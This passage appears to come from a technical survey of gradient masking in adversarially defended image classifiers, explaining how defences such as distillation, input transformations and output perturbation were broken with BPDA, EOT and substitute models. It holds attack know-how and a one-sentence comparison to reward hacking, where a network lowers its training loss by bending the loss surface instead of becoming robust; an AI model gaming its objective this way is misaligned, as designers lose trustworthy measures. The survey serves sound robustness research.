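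A stronger attack, adapted to MeanSparse, has since removed the CIFAR-10 gain. RobustBench lists 73.10% for MeanSparse under this attack, below the 73.71% of the same WideResNet without the operator, so the reported improvement of 1.57 points was probably due to masking. The ImageNet record rests on AutoAttack, so masking may have inflated it too. The record also depends on the choice of test images. Reznik and colleagues list 62.3% for a plain Swin-L on a different sample of 1,000 images, slightly more than the record with MeanSparse.

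Other methods that suppress features may also be less robust than they first appear. Gonçalves and colleagues added a module called CIFS to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Robust accuracy rose by 2.2 points under 20-step PGD but fell by 0.6 points under AutoAttack. Their own module, which rescales features smoothly, gained 9.5 points under PGD and 3.0 under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated its benefit about threefold.

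*Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) describes another addition to trained networks, a function that sets some values to zero. The function raised one CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 56.17% to 57.85%. The paper cites the overall AutoAttack result as evidence that white-box attacks still work better than black-box ones. That result cannot show which kind worked better, because it combines three white-box attacks with one black-box attack.

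### Distinguishing a flat function from a saturated one

A flat function changes little anywhere within the budget. A saturated one has a tiny gradient at the image but can change a great deal further away. To distinguish them, a tester takes a finite step across the budget and compares the actual change in the loss with the change that the gradient predicts:

1. Compute g at the clean image, take the step δ = ε·sign(g), and compare L(x + δ) − L(x) with ε·‖g‖₁.
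2. Repeat the comparison at a quarter and half of the budget, to find where the prediction starts to fail.
3. Try perturbations that do not depend on this gradient, such as those from Square Attack or a substitute model. For these, the predicted change is Σgᵢδᵢ.

If the predicted and measured changes in the loss are both small in every direction, the loss surface is probably flat. If the predicted change is small but the measured rise is large, this indicates saturation or a hidden jump. If the predicted rise from the gradient is large but the loss barely changes, the surface is curved and the attack needs smaller steps.

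The third step is essential when the gradient is zero, because sign(g) then gives no direction. This can happen when the winning score is 120 ahead of the others. The other classes' probabilities are then too small for 32-bit arithmetic and are rounded to zero, so the gradient vanishes, as it did for the defensively distilled networks that Ross and Doshi-Velez attacked. A perturbation computed on another model might still reduce the margin by 130 and flip the label. The tester should therefore record the margin between the scores as well as the loss.

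*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) applies similar reasoning to attacks that change only a few pixels. Whether an attacker can rely on the gradient depends on the ratio of the gain it predicts to the curvature, both of which can be measured. The values of γ that Qin and colleagues found give a rough idea of the size of the error on CIFAR-10. If the gradient predicts a rise of 0.63, the prediction is still useful with an error of 0.1 but worthless with an error of 10.

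## How gradient masking works and why attacks get around it

A gradient-based attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, or because the gradient does not lead to the ones that exist. Gradient masking causes the second kind of failure because the gradients are missing, wrong, noisy or vanishing.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One of their examples is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Its output stays constant until a different training image becomes the nearest, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Adversarial examples computed on a smoothed version of the classifier often still fool the original.

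### Why the error stays in place

Suppose that an image has only one pixel value, x = 0.50, and the budget lets an attacker move it anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. The classifier computes a margin, and its label is correct as long as the margin is positive. Here are three possible classifiers:

| Classifier | Margin | At 0.45 | At 0.50 | At 0.55 | Slope at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 10·(0.53 − x) | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −10 |
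| Masked | +1 below 0.53, −1 above | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Robust | 10·(0.57 − x) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −10 |

An attacker who follows the undefended classifier's slope increases x, and the label changes at 0.53. The masked classifier has a slope of zero, so an attack that starts at 0.50 and follows the gradient never moves, and a tester would record the image as safe. But the masked classifier mislabels exactly the same values as the undefended one. The robust classifier's slope is as steep as the undefended classifier's and points the same way, but an attacker who follows it to 0.55 still finds the correct label.

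If an image had only one pixel value, an attacker could simply try both ends of its allowed range. With 3,072 values, there are 2^3,072 combinations of these extremes, too many to try, so standard attacks use the classifier's gradient to decide which way to change each value. Masking the gradient does stop these attacks. But an attacker can use the undefended classifier's gradient instead, because its decision boundary is in the same place and following its gradient leads to the same error.

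### Masking that a network learns by itself

Papernot and colleagues found that adversarial training can mask gradients. They trained a classifier on FGSM examples at ε = 0.15 and attacked it at ε = 0.3. FGSM perturbations computed on the classifier succeeded 10.1% of the time, while those computed on a substitute model succeeded 38.5% of the time. When they trained at ε = 0.3, the rates fell to 0.9% and 1.3%. They concluded that making a model robust to very small perturbations tends to mask its gradients, and that defending against larger ones was more promising. These attacks all took a single step, so the low rates are little evidence of robustness to PGD.

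In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explained how a network learns to mask its gradients. As in catastrophic overfitting, the network can lower its training loss on one-step attacks by bending the loss surface near each image instead of becoming robust. They compared this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

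Their main example was an Inception v3 network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had adversarially trained on ImageNet for an earlier study. At ε = 16/256, its error rate depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 26.6% |
| One gradient step computed on an undefended Inception v4 | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 58.3% |
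| A random step, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

In the last attack, the random step and the gradient step each use half of the budget. This attack was more effective than two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction. The gradient's average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary Inception v3, so a tester who looked only for tiny gradients would have missed the problem.

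### Shattered gradients and BPDA

The design of a defence can also make masking unavoidable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the term "obfuscated gradients" for such defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They found three mechanisms and developed or adapted an attack for each.

A defence shatters gradients when it contains a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels, 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, before the classifier receives the image. Every value between 0.357 and 0.5, such as 0.49, becomes 3/7, or 0.429, so the output is constant over that range and its derivative is zero. At 0.5 the output jumps to 0.571, and the derivative does not exist. Backpropagation through the rounding step therefore gives the attacker a gradient of zero.

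Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) restores the gradient by treating the rounding step differently in the two directions:

1. In the forward pass, round the image and run the classifier as the defence does.
2. In the backward pass, replace the rounding step with the identity function, whose derivative is 1.
3. Use the resulting gradient for an ordinary PGD step on the unrounded image.

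The identity is a reasonable stand-in because the rounded image is close to the original. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the original. If the gradient is positive for a pixel with value 0.49, steps of 2/255 raise the value to 0.498 and then 0.506. The classifier still receives 0.429 after the first step, but the second step crosses the rounding threshold and changes its input to 0.571.

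Rounding does not make the classifier less sensitive on average. Under a budget of 8/255, an attacker can push a pixel value up a level only if it is no more than 8/255 below one of the seven thresholds. If pixel values are evenly distributed, about 22% of them are, and pushing each of those up a level changes the classifier's input by 0.143. The average change is 0.22 × 0.143, or 0.031, equal to the original budget. For the linear score with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, the worst perturbation would still shift the score by about 0.96.

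BPDA works for any layer that has a smooth approximation, not only for those close to the identity. The approximation must replace the layer only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another, because the adversarial examples fooled the approximation instead of the real classifier. Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

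### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding, a more ambitious use of rounding, was meant to break the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value x with a list of l zeros and ones, in which entry k is 1 if x is greater than k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000.

Ordinary PGD cannot attack such a network, because the encoding has no useful derivative. The designers built their own iterative attack on the encoded values and also used it for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, just under 8/255, they reported 50% robust accuracy with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. The 80% result would have been a large advance on the network of Mądry and colleagues, which reached less than 50%.

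In their own results, perturbations transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under the white-box attack. This was a warning that the white-box result might overstate the defence's robustness.

To apply BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each entry of the code with a ramp in the backward pass:

min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

For x = 0.66, the ten ramps give 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up gives the original code, but the six positive entries rise steadily with x, so they have a usable slope that the code lacks.

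| CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.031 | Designers' attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

The encoding alone gave no measurable protection. With adversarial training, the network did worse than one Mądry and colleagues had trained without the encoding, which kept 47% accuracy in the same study. Athalye and colleagues attribute the worse result to the weak attack used in training. The encoding had also masked the gradients from the defenders, so the network never trained on the perturbations that could fool it.

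### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Some defences add randomness to each classification, for example by resizing the image by a random amount or switching off random parts of the network. The gradient then changes from one run to the next, so an attacker who computes it only once may follow mostly noise.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average behaviour instead. If t is one of the random transformations and f the classifier, then

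∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇f(t(x)) ]

The gradient of a randomised defence's average output equals the average of its gradients. The attacker therefore runs the defence k times on the same image, averages the k gradients and takes a PGD step. If the random choices are independent, averaging divides the noise in the gradient by √k.

Suppose the true gradient for one pixel value is 0.1 and the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.3. The gradient from a single run then has the wrong sign about 37% of the time. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.095 and the chance of a wrong sign to about 15%. With 100 runs, the standard deviation falls to 0.03 and the chance of a wrong sign to 0.04%. The attacker doesn't need every sign to be right, so a moderate number of runs is often enough.

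Athalye and colleagues used EOT with k = 10 against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Under EOT, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was below 10%.

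EOT with k = 10 takes ten times as much computation, but Athalye and colleagues reject the extra computation as a measure of security. A defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one but succeeds just as often. Randomness can help only if the average classifier has a better decision boundary than the original, and that claim needs its own evidence.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

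A defence may run a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input, or search for a cleaned-up image in a long optimisation loop. Backpropagating through either process is equivalent to backpropagating through one extremely deep network. If each of 160 rounds halves the gradient, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 10^48. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10^−45, so a gradient that started at 1 becomes zero. If each round doubles the gradient instead, it becomes too large to represent.

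Reparameterisation lets an attacker avoid differentiating through the loop. Suppose the loop g turns any image into one that an image generator h could have produced, and leaves such images unchanged. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where z is the generator's input, and searches over z for an adversarial example close to the original image. Since g(h(z)) = h(z), the gradient only has to pass through the generator and the classifier. An imperfect loop may alter the generator's images enough to make the attack fail. Alternatively, the attacker can use BPDA, treating the whole loop as the identity when computing the gradient.

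Gradients can also vanish in the last layer of an ordinary network. Attackers can then use a different loss function, as they did against defensive distillation.

### Defensive distillation step by step

A classifier usually turns its scores z into probabilities with the softmax function. Defensive distillation adds a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the usual softmax, and higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the following procedure:

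1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network with the same architecture at the same temperature, using these probabilities as labels.
4. Deploy the second network at T = 1.

If the scores stay fixed, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the image. The researchers expected the second network's weights to retain this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, though they said this needed further analysis.

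The defence looked very effective against an attack that changes at most 112 pixel values to make the classifier output a chosen wrong class. At a distillation temperature of T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little change in clean accuracy. Gradients shrank by factors of up to 10^30.

The flaw is that the network learns scores about 100 times as large during training, so that it still produces confident probabilities after dividing them by 100. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the sum of the scores' absolute values on MNIST averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

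Suppose that the correct one of ten classes has a score of 120 and the others have −80, a gap of 200. At T = 1, each wrong class should have a probability of e^−200, or about 10^−87. This is far below the smallest positive 32-bit number, so the computer stores it as zero and the correct class gets a probability of exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the scores is p − y, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest:

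p − y = (1, 0, …, 0) − (1, 0, …, 0) = (0, 0, …, 0)

Backpropagation multiplies this by the derivatives of the earlier layers, so the gradient at the image is exactly zero as well.

Dividing the scores by T = 100 before the softmax reduces the gap to 2. The correct class then has a probability of 45% and each wrong class about 6%, so p − y is −0.55 for the correct class and 0.06 for the others. The division gives the attacker a usable gradient again without changing the order of the classes or the predicted labels.

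Carlini and Wagner made this correction and two smaller changes to the attack. It then made a distilled MNIST network assign the chosen wrong class to 96.4% of the images, changing 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, the comparison does not prove that distillation made the network weaker, but it shows no sign of added protection.

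Using the raw scores instead of the probabilities also prevents the gradient from vanishing, but the choice of loss still matters. One earlier attack used the raw scores and failed on distilled networks. It gave as much weight to a losing class rising from −100 to −90 as to the winning class falling from 10 to 0, although only the fall is likely to change the label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner minimised the gap between the target class t and its strongest rival:

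max_{i≠t} zᵢ − z_t

The gap between the highest score among the other classes and the score of the target class t falls below zero exactly when the label becomes t, however large the scores are. The attacks in "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" succeeded on every image tried, with and without defensive distillation.

Papernot and colleagues had themselves bypassed the defence another way in their 2016 study of black-box attacks. They tested networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they computed it on the distilled network, but succeeded at every temperature when they used a substitute trained only on the distilled network's labels. The substitute had learned roughly the same decision boundary without the oversized scores.

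### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested how common these problems were among defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They examined the nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee, and kept to the threat model each paper had chosen. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they attacked the whole test set. On ImageNet they used 1,000 random images and tried to make the classifier choose a specific wrong class, picked at random, which is harder than causing any misclassification.

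Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and partially defeated the seventh, a generative defence on MNIST that still classified 55% of attacked images correctly. One of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its developers had not proposed it as a defence. It failed even against attacks that did not take it into account.

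The two exceptions both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, in line with the original claim. The other method, which trained on one-step attacks and perturbations from an earlier network, kept about 15% at ε = 0.015, where Mądry and colleagues' approach keeps over 70%. However, its developers had tested it properly and claimed no higher accuracy than this 15%.

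The nine papers show that expert reviewers could not tell masking from robustness by reading the results, but a sample of nine from one conference is not enough to estimate what share of all defences mask gradients. The study also gives some reason to trust adversarial training, because the researchers who broke the other defences tried to break it and could not reduce its claimed robustness.

### Masking by accident

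Masking can occur even in undefended classifiers. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is so easy that some networks became extremely confident, and standard attacks failed on them for the same reason as on distilled networks.

They traced the problem using two similar-looking marks. For one, a ResNet-20 computed scores of 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "not marked", a gap of 97.8. The probability of "not marked" should have been about 3 × 10^−43. The 32-bit format can represent numbers this small only with reduced precision, and this calculation returned zero, which made the gradient zero too. For the other mark, the gap was 36.6 and the probability was about 10^−16, which was large enough to give a gradient. Graphics processors often use a faster, less precise number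 format, which can make the problem worse.

Mahmood and colleagues then attacked the ResNet-20 with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using either the usual loss or the difference between the two scores. They trained one copy of the network only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, and another on these and ambiguous marks. The table gives the robust accuracy of both on clear bubbles.

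| ℓ∞ budget | Ambiguous marks included, usual loss | Ambiguous marks included, score difference | Clear bubbles only, usual loss | Clear bubbles only, score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 32/255 | 64.7% | 0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| 64/255 | 64.5% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 255/255 | 64.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

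The results under the usual loss cannot be right. Robust accuracy should never rise with the budget, because a larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation. At 255/255, the attacker can replace an empty bubble with a filled one, so no classifier should score above zero.

For the network trained with ambiguous marks, none of the apparent robustness was real. The second network had masked gradients but also some real robustness, since it still classified 99.5% of images correctly at 16/255 when the attack used the score difference. Evidence of masking therefore shows that a measurement is unreliable, but not that the classifier is fragile. The second network's robustness came with lower accuracy on ambiguous marks. It correctly labelled only 79% of a test set that contained them, compared with 91% for the network trained on them.

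### Masking against attackers who see only outputs

BPDA, EOT and the corrected softmax all assume the attacker can run the defence and backpropagate through the network. But many classifiers are available only as online services that return class probabilities. An attacker can still estimate the gradient by making small changes to an image and measuring how the probabilities change, or can try random changes and keep the ones that help, as Square Attack does. The best remaining argument for deliberate masking is that an operator can disrupt this search without retraining the classifier or losing any accuracy.

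Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) propose a defence of this kind in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. The attacker wants to reduce f, the probability of the top class minus that of the runner-up. For each query, the defence computes the true gradient of f and alters the returned probabilities so that the gradient they imply points as far from the true one as possible. It never changes the top class, and it limits the total change to the probabilities. The alteration contains no random noise, so an attacker cannot average it away.

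For a random search with very small steps, the chance that the altered probabilities are wrong about whether a step helps the attack is θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the true and the implied gradient. At 90° they are wrong half the time. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was about 25° to 28°, which implies errors on roughly 15% of steps. Square Attack takes larger steps, so the formula is only approximate for it.

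Javeri and colleagues allowed each attack 1,000 queries per image, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate against a ResNet-18 from 99.4% to 30.7%. On ImageNet, the rate against a vision transformer fell from 97.9% to 33.8%. Clean accuracy did not change, and classification took about 15% longer. However, the defence made the probabilities less trustworthy for customers who use them to judge how certain the classifier is. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2.

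The adaptive tests are too weak to show much about what an attacker who understood the defence could achieve. One used EOT, which averages ten outputs for the same query, but this defence returns the same output every time, so averaging only wastes queries. That attack succeeded on 24.0% of the ImageNet images. The other, which reverses direction when progress stalls, succeeded on 30.1%. Both did worse than the ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8%.

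A more basic limitation is that the defence, by design, never changes the top class, so an attacker who reads only the label faces the undefended classifier. Label-only attacks and adversarial examples transferred from another model therefore work as well as before. Javeri and colleagues include neither type of attack in their main experiments. They correctly point out that label-only attacks usually need more queries than attacks that use the probabilities, but the defence does not increase the number a label-only attack needs.

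An attacker can train a substitute model with few queries. In their 2016 study, Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, and discarded the probabilities that Amazon returned. They started with 100 images, asked for their labels and trained a substitute. They then altered each image in the direction to which the substitute was most sensitive, asked for the new labels and trained again. After three rounds, they had made 800 queries. FGSM examples from the substitute then fooled Amazon's classifier 96.2% of the time and Google's 88.9%. The images were simple digits and the perturbation budget was a large 0.3, so photographs would be harder to attack. But the same 800 queries covered all 10,000 test images, whereas Javeri and colleagues allowed their attackers 1,000 queries for each image.

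Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model should assume the attacker knows at least the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries. Such an attacker can train a close substitute, and altering the classifier's output probabilities does not protect against attacks built with that substitute. Gradient confusion is therefore useful mainly to an operator who strictly limits queries and whose attackers have no good substitute. Even then, it only delays an attack, because it does not move the classifier's decision boundary.

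## Transforming the image before classification

Input transformations are easy to add to an existing network. They appeared very effective in early tests, most of which used attackers that did not account for the transformation.

### What each transformation does to the pixels

Bit-depth reduction stores each pixel value with fewer bits. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, kept three of the usual eight bits, which leaves eight levels instead of 256. This erases any change too small to push a value to another level, but it also breaks smooth shading into visible bands.

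JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns from flat to very fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern rather than the value of each pixel. It usually rounds the finest patterns most coarsely, so it should remove faint, fine-grained noise, along with some real texture.

A Gaussian filter smooths the image by replacing each pixel value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, while a median filter uses the middle value. Suppose nine neighbouring values are all 0.40 and an attacker sets one of them to 1. The plain average rises by 0.067, but the median stays at 0.40. If the attacker instead raises all nine values by 0.03, both rise by 0.03. A median filter can therefore erase changes to a few scattered pixels, but neither filter removes a perturbation that is smooth over a small area. Both filters also blur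 fine detail that the classifier may need.

Total variation minimisation discards a random half of the pixel values and rebuilds the image x as the smoothest image z that roughly agrees with the rest:

min_z ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ·TV(z)

M is 1 for the values it keeps and 0 for the others, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Guo and colleagues set λ to 0.03. The method suppresses small, scattered variations, including genuine texture. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the method also slows classification, because it has to solve an optimisation problem for every image.

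Image quilting rebuilds the input image from patches of other images. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 × 5 pixels from clean training images, replaced each part of the input with a similar patch, and cut the overlaps to hide the seams. The result contains none of the attacker's pixels, although those pixels still influence which patches the method selects.

Random resizing and padding leave most of the perturbation in the image but move it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and placed it at a random position on a black 331 × 331 square. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image. Guo and colleagues tested a related method that averages the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops.

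The loss of clean accuracy varies widely between transformations. Random resizing and padding, applied without any retraining, caused errors on only 0.7% to 2.7% of the images that the networks had labelled correctly. Quilting severely reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network. When Guo and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on transformed images, its clean accuracy was 69.7% with quilting, 66.3% with total variation minimisation and 65.4% with cropping, compared with about 76% for the ordinary network.

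### When rounding enlarges a perturbation

With eight levels, one of the rounding thresholds is at 0.5. Suppose that an attacker raises two pixel values by the full budget of 8/255, or about 0.031:

| Original value | Perturbed value | Original after rounding | Perturbed after rounding | Change that reaches the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.430 | 0.461 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0 |
| 0.480 | 0.511 | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0.143 |

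Rounding removes the first change and more than quadruples the second. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) also warns that a poorly built transformation of this kind may enlarge the perturbation.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can exploit it under an ℓ2 budget. Raising the second value by only 0.021 pushes it over the threshold, whereas changing the first would waste part of the budget. The attacker can therefore change only values close to a threshold, and rounding makes each of those changes about seven times as large.

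### Results against attackers who ignore the transformation

Guo and colleagues tested their defences on ImageNet with perturbations whose ℓ2 norm averaged about 6% of the image's. In one experiment, the attacker computed the perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50, without knowing the retrained network or the transformation. A network retrained with quilting labelled 64% to 66% of the attacked images correctly, a few percentage points below its accuracy on unperturbed images.

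In a harder test, the attacker had access to the retrained network but left the transformation out of the attack. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, in the last two rows, search for the smallest ℓ2 change that changes the predicted label. The researchers then scaled the perturbations to the intended size.

| Attack on the retrained network | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
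| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| Repeated FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% |

FGSM did the most damage in the total variation results, which is a warning sign because it takes a single step and should be the weakest attack. The stronger attacks had optimised their perturbations for a network without the transformation, and much of that optimisation was wasted.

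An adversarially trained network scored 1.8% under DeepFool in the same comparison, so the transformations looked about 20 times as robust. However, Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the attacker knew all of that network's defence but only part of theirs.

Xie and colleagues gave their attackers more information. The table shows an Inception v3 network's accuracy on images it had labelled correctly before the attack.

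| Attack | Unaware of the randomisation | Optimised for one version | Optimised for 21 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

Knowing one of the 12,528 versions hardly helped attackers, but optimising for 21 versions made every attack stronger. Xie and colleagues did not try to optimise for all of them because they considered it computationally impossible.

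### Results against attackers who include it

An attacker can sample random versions of the transformed image instead of covering them all. Athalye and colleagues did this with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over a sample at each step. EOT reduced the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' defence from 32.8% to 0.0% at ε = 0.031, even when an attack had to work ten times out of ten to count as successful.

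They also broke all five transformations that Guo and colleagues tested. For cropping they used EOT alone, for bit-depth reduction and JPEG they used BPDA with the identity as the stand-in, and for total variation minimisation and quilting they used both methods. Accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest defence. They give the perturbation budget as 1% of the image's ℓ2 length, the smallest that Guo and colleagues considered, although the equivalent average change per pixel value differs between their text and their table (0.05 or 0.005).

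These attacks succeed because the defended classifier consists of the transformation and the network together, and its decision boundary can be as close to the image as it was without the transformation. A perturbation computed on the network alone can fail to cross that boundary. When Xie and colleagues enlarged images only slightly, from 330 × 330 to 331 × 331 pixels, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 2.6% to 97.8%. This attack minimises the perturbation, so its images tend to lie just across the network's own boundary, where almost any disturbance can move them back.

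An attacker who includes the transformation in the attack searches for perturbations that still work after it is applied. Against a Gaussian filter, for example, the gradient of the whole pipeline leads the attacker towards smooth perturbations, which pass through the filter. Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be random and non-differentiable, but these two properties mainly make it harder for the attacker to use gradients and do not by themselves change the decision boundary.

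### Whether retraining cancels random protection

Random transformations could still work if they were strong enough. In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, gave a general argument against this hope:

1. A random transformation strong enough to disrupt attacks also makes an ordinary classifier mislabel clean images.
2. To recover that accuracy, the defender trains the classifier on transformed images until it becomes invariant, meaning that it gives an image the same label with or without the transformation.
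3. An invariant classifier has the same adversarial examples with or without the transformation, so the transformation no longer protects it.

Random resizing and padding reduces accuracy only slightly, even without retraining, but it also provides little protection. Gao and colleagues attacked it with ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD), using one randomly transformed version of the image per step, and succeeded on every image after 200 steps. Against random cropping, the same attack succeeded on 99% of images after 1,000 steps. Earlier attacks using expectation over transformation (EOT) had needed 30,000 gradient computations per image in both cases. PGD takes so many small steps that it averages over a modest amount of randomness even with one version per step.

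The second premise is logically too strong. Clean accuracy requires only that transformed natural images get the right labels, which is possible without full invariance, where labels stay unchanged on every possible image, including adversarial ones. Gao and colleagues themselves suggest looking for defences whose randomness affects only adversarial images.

Their experiments show that ordinary retraining does not produce such a defence. They fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using up to six transformations from a defence called BaRT, such as blurring, swirling and added noise. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on clean images above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. When Gaussian noise was the only transformation, fine-tuning weakened the defence but left it partly effective.

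The third premise follows from the definition of invariance, but it concerns only what the transformation adds, and the retraining may itself move the decision boundary. Randomised smoothing trains a classifier on noisy images and takes a majority vote over its predictions for many noisy copies of the input. This makes it possible to prove that small perturbations cannot change some of the labels, but it lowers accuracy. The ResNet-50 networks that Gao and colleagues used had 67% accuracy on ImageNet with noise of standard deviation 0.25 and 57% with 0.50, compared with 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

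Gao and colleagues also prove the trade-off for a simple problem in which each "image" is a single number. The two classes follow normal distributions centred on −1 and +1, each with standard deviation 1, and the classifier goes by the number's sign. An attacker can shift the number by up to 1, and the defence adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to correct for the noise's mean. The first two columns come from the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, and the third follows from its formulas.

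| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct labels that survive the attack | Robust accuracy over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, original threshold | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained threshold | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained threshold, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The noise never increases the share of all inputs that the classifier labels correctly under attack. It only leaves the attacker fewer correct labels to overturn. Noise seems to help, and retraining seems to undo the benefit, in the second column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness.

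The result depends on the budget. If the attacker can shift the number by only 0.5, the same formulas give a robust accuracy of 69% without the defence, 61% with noise and 64% after retraining, so the noise lowers accuracy and retraining recovers part of the loss. With a budget of 1.5, the figures are 31%, 39% and 36%. In this example, retraining lowers robust accuracy over all inputs only when the budget is greater than 1.

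The theorem is weak evidence about photographs because it covers only one-dimensional data and added noise. The BaRT experiment is more persuasive because an attack success rate near 100% leaves almost no correct labels, however they are counted.

### Learned compression

Neural networks can also learn to compress images. An encoder reduces the image to a compact code, and a decoder reconstructs the image from it. Training minimises

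rate + λ·distortion − β·realism

where the rate is the size of the code and distortion measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. Realism measures how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural images. A compressor trained for realism replaces lost detail with plausible inventions, such as new leaf texture on a tree.

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested several compressors in front of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Hyperprior is a standard learned compressor that is not trained for realism, HiFiC is a comparable one that is, and CRDR has an adjustable realism setting. The attacks in the table used a budget of 4/255 and ten PGD steps.

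| Compressor | Clean accuracy | Attacker ignores the compressor | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
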